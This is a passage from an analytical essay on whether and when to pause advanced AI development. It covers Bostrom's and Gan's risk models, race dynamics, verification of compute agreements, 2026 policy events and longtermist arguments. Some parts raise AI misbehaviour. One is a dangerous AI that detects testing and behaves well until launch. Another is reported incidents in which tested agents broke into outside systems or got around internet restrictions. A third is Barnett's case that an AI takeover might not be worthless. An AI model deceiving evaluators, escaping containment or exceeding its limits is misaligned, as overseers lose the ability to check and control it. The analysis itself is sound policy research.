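Developers will not know the risk exactly, so Bostrom also models a pause that ends when the evidence looks good enough. In his model, the risk when AGI arrives might be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and people consider each equally likely, which makes the average 50%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

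Leaving aside the effect of the safety work itself, passing one test of this kind lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing it raises the risk to about 80%. A second pass lowers it to about 12%. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date would not allow. In most of Bostrom's cases, they launch within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous.

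This result depends on dangerous systems usually failing the tests. An AI with the goal of escaping human control might detect that it was being tested and behave well until after the launch. If the most dangerous systems passed as often as the safe ones, developers could not tell from a pass which kind they had built. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

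### Waiting when the benefit is income

In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's model, in which AI raises income but carries a yearly risk of extinction. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk, and he asks whether people should first pause for six months if that would cut the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Unlike Jones's simplest model, Houlden's has the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off.

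The pause helps in only a few of his cases. In all of them, extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer, and either people discount the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases, it lowers that value by around 0.4% because people wait longer for the extra income.

Houlden then looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of pausing cut the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. At the 10% rate, pauses of five and 13 years reduce a 1% yearly risk to about 0.6% and 0.27%. His original results suggested that pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly, and only if people either discounted the future lightly or still valued extra income highly when rich.

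In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results. The code had stopped at solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses in more cases. Houlden left the old table in the post, but it is not reliable evidence that long pauses are rarely justified. His correction does not mention the six-month results.

Discounting the future more heavily makes people less willing to pause in Houlden's model but more willing in Bostrom's basic one. This is because AI starts raising incomes at once in Houlden's model, while most of the benefit in Bostrom's comes much later. Neither model covers how a pause would make AI safer. Houlden points out that a pause alone is unlikely to help unless people also invest in safety research.

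### How much must research achieve?

The most important number in all these calculations is the share of the risk that a year of research removes. Nobody has measured it, but the marginal rule gives the smallest share that would justify waiting one more year.

| Risk if AI is launched today | Needed if AI would prevent every death | Needed if delay costs 10.4 million lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 13% |
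| 2% | 38% | 6% |
| 5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% can justify waiting even if safety research reduces it slowly, but someone who puts it at 1% needs research to reduce it very quickly. In Barnett's example, research halves a 2% risk in ten years, or by about 7% a year. That is far less than the 38% a year needed to justify waiting if AI would save everyone. If a year's delay instead means 10.4 million deaths, it is just enough to justify waiting for the first year, but not for the whole decade.

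In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. One promise is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The other is a deadline, which limits how long AI development may fall behind its original schedule, to prevent a rival from overtaking. Gan defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill everyone.

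His example begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The developer spends half of its computing power on making AI more capable, 45% on serving customers and 5% on safety.

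Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgments, that strict rules could lower the 75% to about 40%. He models those rules as a 12-month pause at the start. To produce that drop, each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over a year, compared with the 10% a year that Bostrom labels moderate progress.

### Learning first, then catching up

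Under Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", the developer uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months and makes no capability progress. It then follows its original development schedule one year late.

Gan expects the developer's computing power to quadruple during the year, which would make the second stage less of a sacrifice than it sounds. An eighth of the total would then be enough for the capability research that would have taken half before, leaving seven-eighths for safety. Customers get no service until development ends in month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received.

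Both promises hold under this policy only if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at Gan's assumed value. Under a less drastic version, with 7.5 months of learning and some service throughout the second stage, customers lose 4.1% over five years. Both promises then hold only if research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, and the chance of catastrophe at that level is 8%.

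A developer may be unable to keep both a promise to hold AI's danger below a ceiling and a promise to delay by no more than a year. Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even with all the computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of permitted delay. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take longer than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

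More computing power does not solve this problem, because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns. With 20 times as much computing power, safety research goes only 2.7 times as fast.

The fall from 75% to 8% therefore follows from Gan's assumptions about safety research and is not independent evidence that such research works. He describes his inputs as judgments, not estimates. He also cites lower figures for the risk, including 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The model also leaves out ordinary deaths during a pause. But these would amount to at most 0.76% of people for a year's delay, so on Gan's assumptions a pause would be worthwhile even at a 5% risk.

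Slowing down can also make things worse. In one of his examples, a regulator sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, leaving only 7.7% for capability research. If safety research were useless, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer running each dangerous model without learning how to control it.

### When should the pause come?

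Under Gan's standard assumptions, a 12-month pause works best at the start of the 18 months. If the developer moves its capability research into safety during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. A pause beginning in the last month or so would raise the risk, because the developer would have a very dangerous system during the pause and little development left in which to use what it learned about safety.

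A later pause is better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. Gan tries a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge stops being useful. The best pause then starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

Gan's pause would come earlier than Bostrom's but later than a pause today, because it starts after AI has automated software engineering. They disagree mainly about how safely a developer can hold a powerful system while studying it. Bostrom's model assumes that AGI endangers nobody until launch, while Gan's treats a system as dangerous for as long as the developer runs it. If AI can escape or cause harm during testing, the safest pause comes before developers have the system that Bostrom wants them to study.

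### Amodei's year or two

According to Gan's summary of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, slower progress in capabilities could give researchers another year or two for safety work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

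A two-year delay would also postpone the cures that Amodei forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace*. About 124 million people, or 1.5% of the world's population, would die in that time. Even if AI could have saved them all, the delay would be worthwhile if research during it removed about 6% of an initial risk of 20%, or about 29% of an initial risk of 5%. If AI could have prevented only 10.4 million deaths per year of delay, removing 5% of the 5% risk would be enough.

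Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a two-year pause now could achieve more than a longer one would have earlier. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not an estimate that regulators can rely on. To check his claim, researchers would need to know how much their methods reduce the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. They can measure progress on tests of current models, but they cannot be sure the same methods will work on much stronger ones.

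A pause meant to last two years might also go on much longer. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month suspension of its plans to extend the lives of its nuclear power plants. It then decided to phase out nuclear power and closed its last plants in 2023. Bostrom fears that a pause in AI could similarly turn into a permanent ban. He also warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, leaving people less time to adapt than they would have had without it.

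The launch of advanced AI could be delayed forever even if nobody wanted a ban. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are distant, so people may postpone it again. The decision might also always be made by people who are neither very old nor very sick and have time to wait. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant developer or an international body could keep postponing the launch.

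## Does slowing down hand the lead to less careful developers?

In Bostrom's timing formula and Gan's pacing rules, a single decision-maker controls the launch. But several companies in the United States and China are building advanced AI, and if one pauses, the others can carry on. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that Andreessen and Aschenbrenner, among others, have used this to argue against slowing down. If the most careful developer pauses, a less careful one may launch first, and everyone could end up in more danger.

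Let q be the chance that the rival launches first, L the catastrophe probability if the leader does, and R the catastrophe probability if the rival does. Catastrophe here means that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control. Then

total risk = (1 − q) × L + q × R

Suppose the leader's AI carries a 10% risk and the rival's carries 20%, and the rival has a 10% chance of winning. The total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. A pause lets the leader cut its own risk to 6%. If the rival's chance of winning stays at 10%, the total falls to 7.4%, but if it rises to 50%, the total rises to 13%. If q is the rival's chance of winning after the pause, the total is 6% + q × 14%, which exceeds the original 11% when q is above about 36%.

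The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions. The rival starts with a 10% chance of winning in every row.

| Case | Leader's risk | Rival's risk | Pause backfires if the rival's chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10%, then 6% | 20% | 36% |
| Rival is reckless | 10%, then 6% | 50% | 18% |
| Pause achieves little | 10%, then 9% | 20% | 18% |
| Leader is less careful than it seems | 15%, then 9% | 20% | 59% |
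| Rival adopts the leader's safety methods | 10%, then 6% | 20%, then 12% | 83% |

A leader that publishes its safety research during the pause therefore has much less to fear from losing. But some people would dislike a rival's victory even if its AI were safe, because they expect the winner to dominate the world. If they consider that outcome half as bad as a catastrophe, the limit in the first row drops from 36% to 17%.

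### Why developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

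Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams do not mind who wins. When e is 1, they think losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Each team then settles on a level of safety that it has no reason to change while the others keep theirs, and

probability of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

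or zero if μ is larger than e × n. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) run a 50% risk of disaster, and five run an 80% risk. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. If μ is 2, two bitter enemies run no risk when neither knows anyone's skill, even its own. By the paper's formulas, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if each also knows the other's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

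Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

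Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can put more into safety as well as speed, but more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm in a market with only a few developers. The model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too rather than press on, because they have less to fear from falling behind.

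### When restraint can last

Fudenberg and Koh examine when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without any government forcing them to. Each can develop AI at any speed from zero to full. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

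A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. The result depends on where λ falls:

| Danger of racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Restraint cannot last |
| λ between the two limits | They may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
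| λ above (1 − g) × α | They can hold back, and all-out racing cannot last |

When α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold.

When the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing than by holding back together. They count only their own profits, so the race may still be terrible for everyone else. When the danger is in the middle range, both would earn more by holding back, but a firm that expects its rival to race earns more by racing too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, but that loss is enough to keep the race going.

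People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that description, which also does not fit the middle range, where each firm does best by copying the other. In that range, trust is the main obstacle, and a firm that could prove it was holding back might persuade its rival to do the same.

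Secrecy makes such proof harder. Suppose two firms hold development to the pace of safety work, which is half of full speed, and either can hide its newest models for a year. A firm that secretly races during that year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival notices. If models stay hidden for too long, restraint can break down even though both firms would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the time before a rival finds out.

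Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend openness about capabilities, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model openness can increase the danger. The models differ in how often developers make choices. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond whenever a rival speeds up, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Real developers also make many decisions over time, which supports the case for openness.

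### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Several concern who develops the technology. Work might go underground or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. If a pause exempted national security, work could shift from civilian companies to the military, which might put more effort into destructive uses, allow less public oversight and be worse at alignment. Calls for a pause could also alert governments to how valuable the technology is and make them compete harder for it.

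Other dangers come from bad timing or bad enforcement. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one that would help. Poorly designed rules could create paperwork that slows useful products without making anything safer. A government that built a powerful surveillance system to enforce a pause might keep it afterwards. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and he also mentions possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research.

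How likely they are depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. In the formula, q hardly rises as long as the developer restarts in time. But the pause can last no longer than the lead. Bostrom puts current leads at "a small number of months" and says it is unclear who is ahead. The 18-month pause in the earlier example would be far too long for one company alone.

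A government moratorium could last longer and would stop every company in the country, but it would create most of the dangers on Bostrom's list and leave foreign rivals free to continue. An international ban with good inspections could stop those rivals too, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue in any country. If the ban lacked good inspections, only secret programmes and the least cooperative states would continue, which is what opponents of a pause fear. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

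### How large are the leads?

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the gap at four to eight months. The group also thinks that if the leading country stopped completely, its rival would need about a year to catch up.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could take longer than the present lead to catch up, because they would lose some of the benefit of following closely. They can now train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind.

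ChinaTalk considers two ways for the United States to slow down. If it limited the computing power that its companies use for research, it would lose some of its lead but probably not all. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so companies lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests. If a step took ten times as much, for example, halving the supply would set companies back only about a third of a step. The other way is to let companies keep building but make them test new models for longer before release. Chinese developers would then have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the American lead might even grow. But longer testing would not slow the growth of capabilities or reduce the danger from models that companies use internally.

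These estimates depend on Chinese companies getting little help from other sources. Spies could steal a model during a pause, and smuggled chips could make up for a shortage. China might also respond to an American pause by spending much more.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, make a pause harder to design. In September 2026, the best closed model scored 58 on an index of AI ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis, while Xiaomi reported 46 for its leading open model. In December, the newsletter *AI #197* said that American companies' closed models had a large lead, and warned that without that lead, some new capabilities could have terrifying consequences. The lead gives software companies and governments time to fix weaknesses before everyone has the same tools. If only the closed developers paused, open models would narrow the gap, and nobody can recall an open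 model once people have copied it.

### Are today's leaders the careful ones?

The rival argument works only if L is well below R. Events in 2026 cast doubt on whether L is that low. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

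None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe. But the companies that many people regard as the most careful could not reliably contain systems much weaker than superintelligence. A safe launch would depend on containing or controlling far more capable systems.

The incidents do not show that other developers are safer. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered or investigated the break-ins, published accounts of them and paused some of their work. A company that watched its agents less closely might have similar incidents and never find out. Outsiders cannot compare L with R because they do not have the same access to every developer.

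A developer's level of care can also change as competition increases. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. *AI #196* reported that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Two months may have been enough to fix the problem, but competition also gives a company strong reasons to conclude that the problem is fixed.

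### Does racing create the danger it is meant to prevent?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that countries which race to build AGI act against their own interests. They think racing makes catastrophe much more likely, partly because it makes technical safety research less likely to succeed and partly because it could destabilise nuclear deterrence. They also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, as many supporters of racing assume. If it could not, losing would be less terrible, and countries would have less reason to take risks to win.

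L and R in the formula both rise when developers hurry. Suppose the leader in the original example speeds up and cuts the rival's chance of winning from 10% to 5%. If the leader's own risk rises from 10% to 12%, and the rival's rises from 20% to 25% as it hurries to keep up, the total risk rises from 11% to 12.7%, even though the leader is more likely to win. A leader that moves faster also gives its followers more to copy.

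Supporters of racing can reply that the rival may hurry regardless of what the leader does. A mathematical model by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that countries' incentives will keep favouring acceleration. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful to me". If he is right, restraint by one country would raise q and leave R unchanged.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, want the United States to improve safety on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. The steps it can take alone matter here because they do not depend on China's agreement. Better security against theft, for instance, would make it harder for a rival to overtake the United States during a pause, and sharing safety methods would make the rival less dangerous if it won.

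### Could rivals check an agreement?

Arms control gives some reason to think that rivals could verify an agreement to slow down. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, American inspectors spent years outside a Soviet factory, checking what left the gates. Large AI data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity. But inspectors would have to know how the chips inside were being used, because companies use the same chips to serve customers and to develop stronger models.

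Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. Companies would then shift most of the computing power they use for making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. In one illustration, capability research's share of computing power falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to reach a more lasting agreement.

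Some kinds of progress would be harder for auditors to detect. A researcher may need few chips to discover a more efficient way to train models, and could share it with a secret project.

### Where governments and companies stood in December 2026

The US government favours speed but accepts some cooperation. In September it signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that such an accord would not slow the race in its model. In November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his word for AI in general, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called for care about its "bad elements". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the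 government would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has licensed some.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and that Bessent said the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA noted that no written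 statement from the talks included it. Nothing announced so far would let either country check how fast the other is developing AI.

By September, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July. It urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, joined Altman in supporting the idea of slower progress.

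On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay calling for these measures to become law. He wants companies to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it, and regulators to be able to block dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists another proposal, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. OpenAI has also agreed to admit some outside evaluators and proposed tracking progress by how well each company's basic models predict text.

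Critics suspect that rules of this kind would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. Bueno de Mesquita suggests another commercial motive for supporting them, since a rule binding everyone would relieve a company of the pressure to cut corners to keep up. Either motive could lead a company to support rules that make AI safer, but a company seeking protection would also have reason to prefer rules that small competitors could not afford to follow.

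Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei said the delay would continue if security had not improved enough by January. This resembles Bostrom's case of a developer using up its own lead, although it is unclear whether Anthropic has a lead over OpenAI or Google. Six weeks is about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead over China, so even a complete halt of that length would be unlikely to let Chinese developers take the lead.

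## Should future generations outweigh the people alive now?

Most of the calculations above count only people alive now. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known case for counting future generations too. It came out more than twenty years before his paper on how the living could gain from superintelligence.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 argument begins as a case for haste. Stars give off vast amounts of unused energy, which a civilisation with very advanced technology could use to support happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. On that estimate, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives. If minds could run on computers, Bostrom put the loss at about 10²⁹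 lives a second.

These figures seem to make speed the most important thing in the world, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that the future would last T years and that each year would be equally valuable. To cut the risk of extinction by r, it is worth accepting a delay of up to

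r × T

If T is a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". Even a cut of one in a hundred million is worth ten years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put reducing existential risk far ahead of speed. Bostrom coined his title, "Astronomical waste", for the loss from delay, but later writers mostly use it for the value that extinction would destroy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

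The argument for accepting long delays to reduce extinction risk depends on humanity surviving for a very long time. If people always faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and cutting the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point would be worth only ten years of delay. The argument therefore works only if the yearly risk eventually falls close to zero, which MacAskill and others hope will happen but nobody can guarantee. AI must also be dangerous enough for delay to matter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the main arguments for AI catastrophe also weaken the case for putting the far future first.

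### Why Bostrom's later paper points the other way

The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. A ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, but nearly 9% of the people now alive would die during it. If only people now alive count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of at most about 16 months, because 0.76% of people die each year.

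The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus on the living "very uncharacteristic" of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism. Bostrom says he planned to analyse timing from the impersonal view too, but left it out because the paper was already too long. He says he may never do that analysis. He also sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds, although he thinks they matter.

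The person-affecting view has some appeal, because someone who is never born does not miss anything, and few people think couples have a duty to produce as many happy children as they can. But the view is harder to defend over long periods. A pause of several decades would change which people met and when they had children, so after a few generations almost everyone born would be someone who would not have existed without the pause. On a strict person-affecting view, a policy that made everyone in 2300 miserable would then harm no one, because they would not otherwise have existed.

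One critic of Bostrom's paper thought the person-affecting view was far from how people want governments to make decisions. The critic argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on the distant future than on people alive today, and often leave later generations with large debts. He also defended working out what follows from a respected moral view, even if that view is not the whole truth. Bostrom and the critic can both be right, since people may care about humanity's survival without valuing each future person as much as themselves.

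Even on a person-affecting view, the future has some weight because living people have wishes about it. A reader of Bostrom's post pointed out that people want their children to thrive and the world to go on. A calculation that adds up only years of life leaves those wishes out.

Another reader compared two ways of launching superintelligence. The first has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the second is certain to kill a random 20% of people. If both give survivors the same long lives, Bostrom's formula treats them as equally good. But the second always leaves survivors who can have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it. The reader thought that if the second is horrible, the first must be worse. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the expected results are the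 same.

The same reader worried that a launch would never come, because the people alive each year would choose to wait again. In Bostrom's main formula, this wouldn't happen, because the level of risk at which people launch stays the same from year to year. With realistic death rates, people would postpone the launch, but not forever. In the earlier case with a 20% risk, people alive now would plan to launch in about eight years. By then, deaths and births would have made the population younger than the original group, and people would prefer to wait about two more years. Repeated postponements would move the launch to about year 11.

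### Would a future run by AI be worthless?

Matthew Barnett accepts that a utilitarian would consider the loss of the entire future enormous, but doubts that an AI takeover would cause it. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation, whereas AIs that killed or permanently disempowered humanity might build one themselves and spread across the galaxy. If they had experiences and preferences, their lives could have value too. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett argued that the usual case for delay overlooks this difference and depends on a preference for the human species.

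He compares a takeover to the way each generation dies and the next replaces it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* uses the example of hunter-gatherer cultures that war and slavery wiped out. The world ended for their members, but humanity continued. The comparison is limited because parents usually raise and teach the generation that replaces them, while an AI might share none of humanity's values.

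Barnett argues that if AI successors might be as valuable as human ones, concern for the far future no longer settles whether to delay AI. The interests of living people then become decisive, and he thinks they favour acceleration unless the risk is high.

How much this weakens the case for delay depends on the expected value of an AI-run future. Let v be that value as a share of the value of a human-run future. The longest delay worth accepting becomes

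r × (1 − v) × T

If AI successors are worth 50% as much as human ones, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth a delay of 5 million years, instead of the 10 million it would be worth if they had no value. If they are worth 99% as much, it is still worth a delay of 100,000 years. The longtermist case for delay disappears only if AI successors are worth almost exactly as much as human ones, or more.

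Critics give several reasons why v might be low. AIs might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them could contain no well-being. They might also pursue goals with no moral value, as in the standard example of an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. One commenter argued that human minds are the only guide people have to what is valuable, so AIs with different goals would probably make the universe worse by human standards.

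Barnett replied that this means judging AIs by the standards he is questioning, and that humans disagree about values too. He grants that unconscious AIs, or AIs that caused great suffering, would give utilitarians a good reason to delay. But many people who worry about AI risk also think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on whether it is biological, so they should expect some AIs to be conscious. He thinks an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than a human one, and that without evidence people should not assume it would be worse.

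But a cautious guess could put v, the average, below 100%. Someone who gave AI successors a 50% chance of being worth nothing and a 50% chance of being as valuable as humans would set v at 50%. To raise it to 100%, they would have to think AI successors could be much more valuable than humans, for example because they lived longer and happier lives. If they thought that likely enough, v could exceed 100%, and a strict utilitarian might have to welcome a takeover that killed everyone.

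Many people would reject that conclusion because they value human survival for its own sake. One commenter said they preferred a continuing human civilisation to an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett's criticism does not apply to them, since they do not claim to be impartial utilitarians. But they do have to say how much human survival is worth compared with the lives that would be lost through delay.

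A pause could also help if AI successors do matter, because developers would have more time to make them cooperative and capable of good lives. Barnett answers that extra time does not guarantee better AIs, because developers might use it to make AIs more obedient, which could lock in human prejudices.

### Would faster progress benefit future generations?

Barnett's argument removes one objection to accelerating AI, but it does not show that later generations would benefit. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Toby Ord questions whether they would, even though faster progress would give each generation better technology. He uses the approach from his *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve showing how good things are at each moment.

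Ord imagines all progress, including in science, the economy and moral norms, happening one year earlier. The result depends on what eventually ends humanity. Suppose life improves steadily for ten years, from a quality of 1 in the first year to 10 in the last.

| Case | Quality of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3 ... 10 | 55 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4 ... 11 | 65 |
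| Progress a year ahead, end comes a year earlier | 2, 3, 4 ... 10 | 54 |

If an outside event such as an asteroid ends humanity, its date does not depend on progress, so faster progress replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at a higher one. But if a dangerous invention ends humanity, faster progress brings that invention forward, and people lose a year and gain nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

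He says economists usually miss the problem because their models assume progress continues forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. Discounting the future would restore a reason for speed, but only by giving less weight to the people who would bear the loss.

Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and his argument leaves room for a reply. Speeding up progress by a year raises the expected total when

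chance that the end date is fixed × quality of the final year > quality of this year

In the example, a chance above 1 in 11, or about 9%, is enough. If life in the distant future could be a thousand times as good as it is now, a chance above 0.1% would be enough. But the gain is never more than one very good year. In a future that lasted a million such years, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would also be worth about one very good year.

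Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model suggests that faster growth might have a different benefit, getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner and making its future longer. Ord is open to arguments of this kind, though he doubts that protection from natural disasters would add much. His own argument is about speeding up progress in general, not AI alone. Speeding up only AI could let it outpace safety research.

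### Does the case for a pause need enormous numbers?

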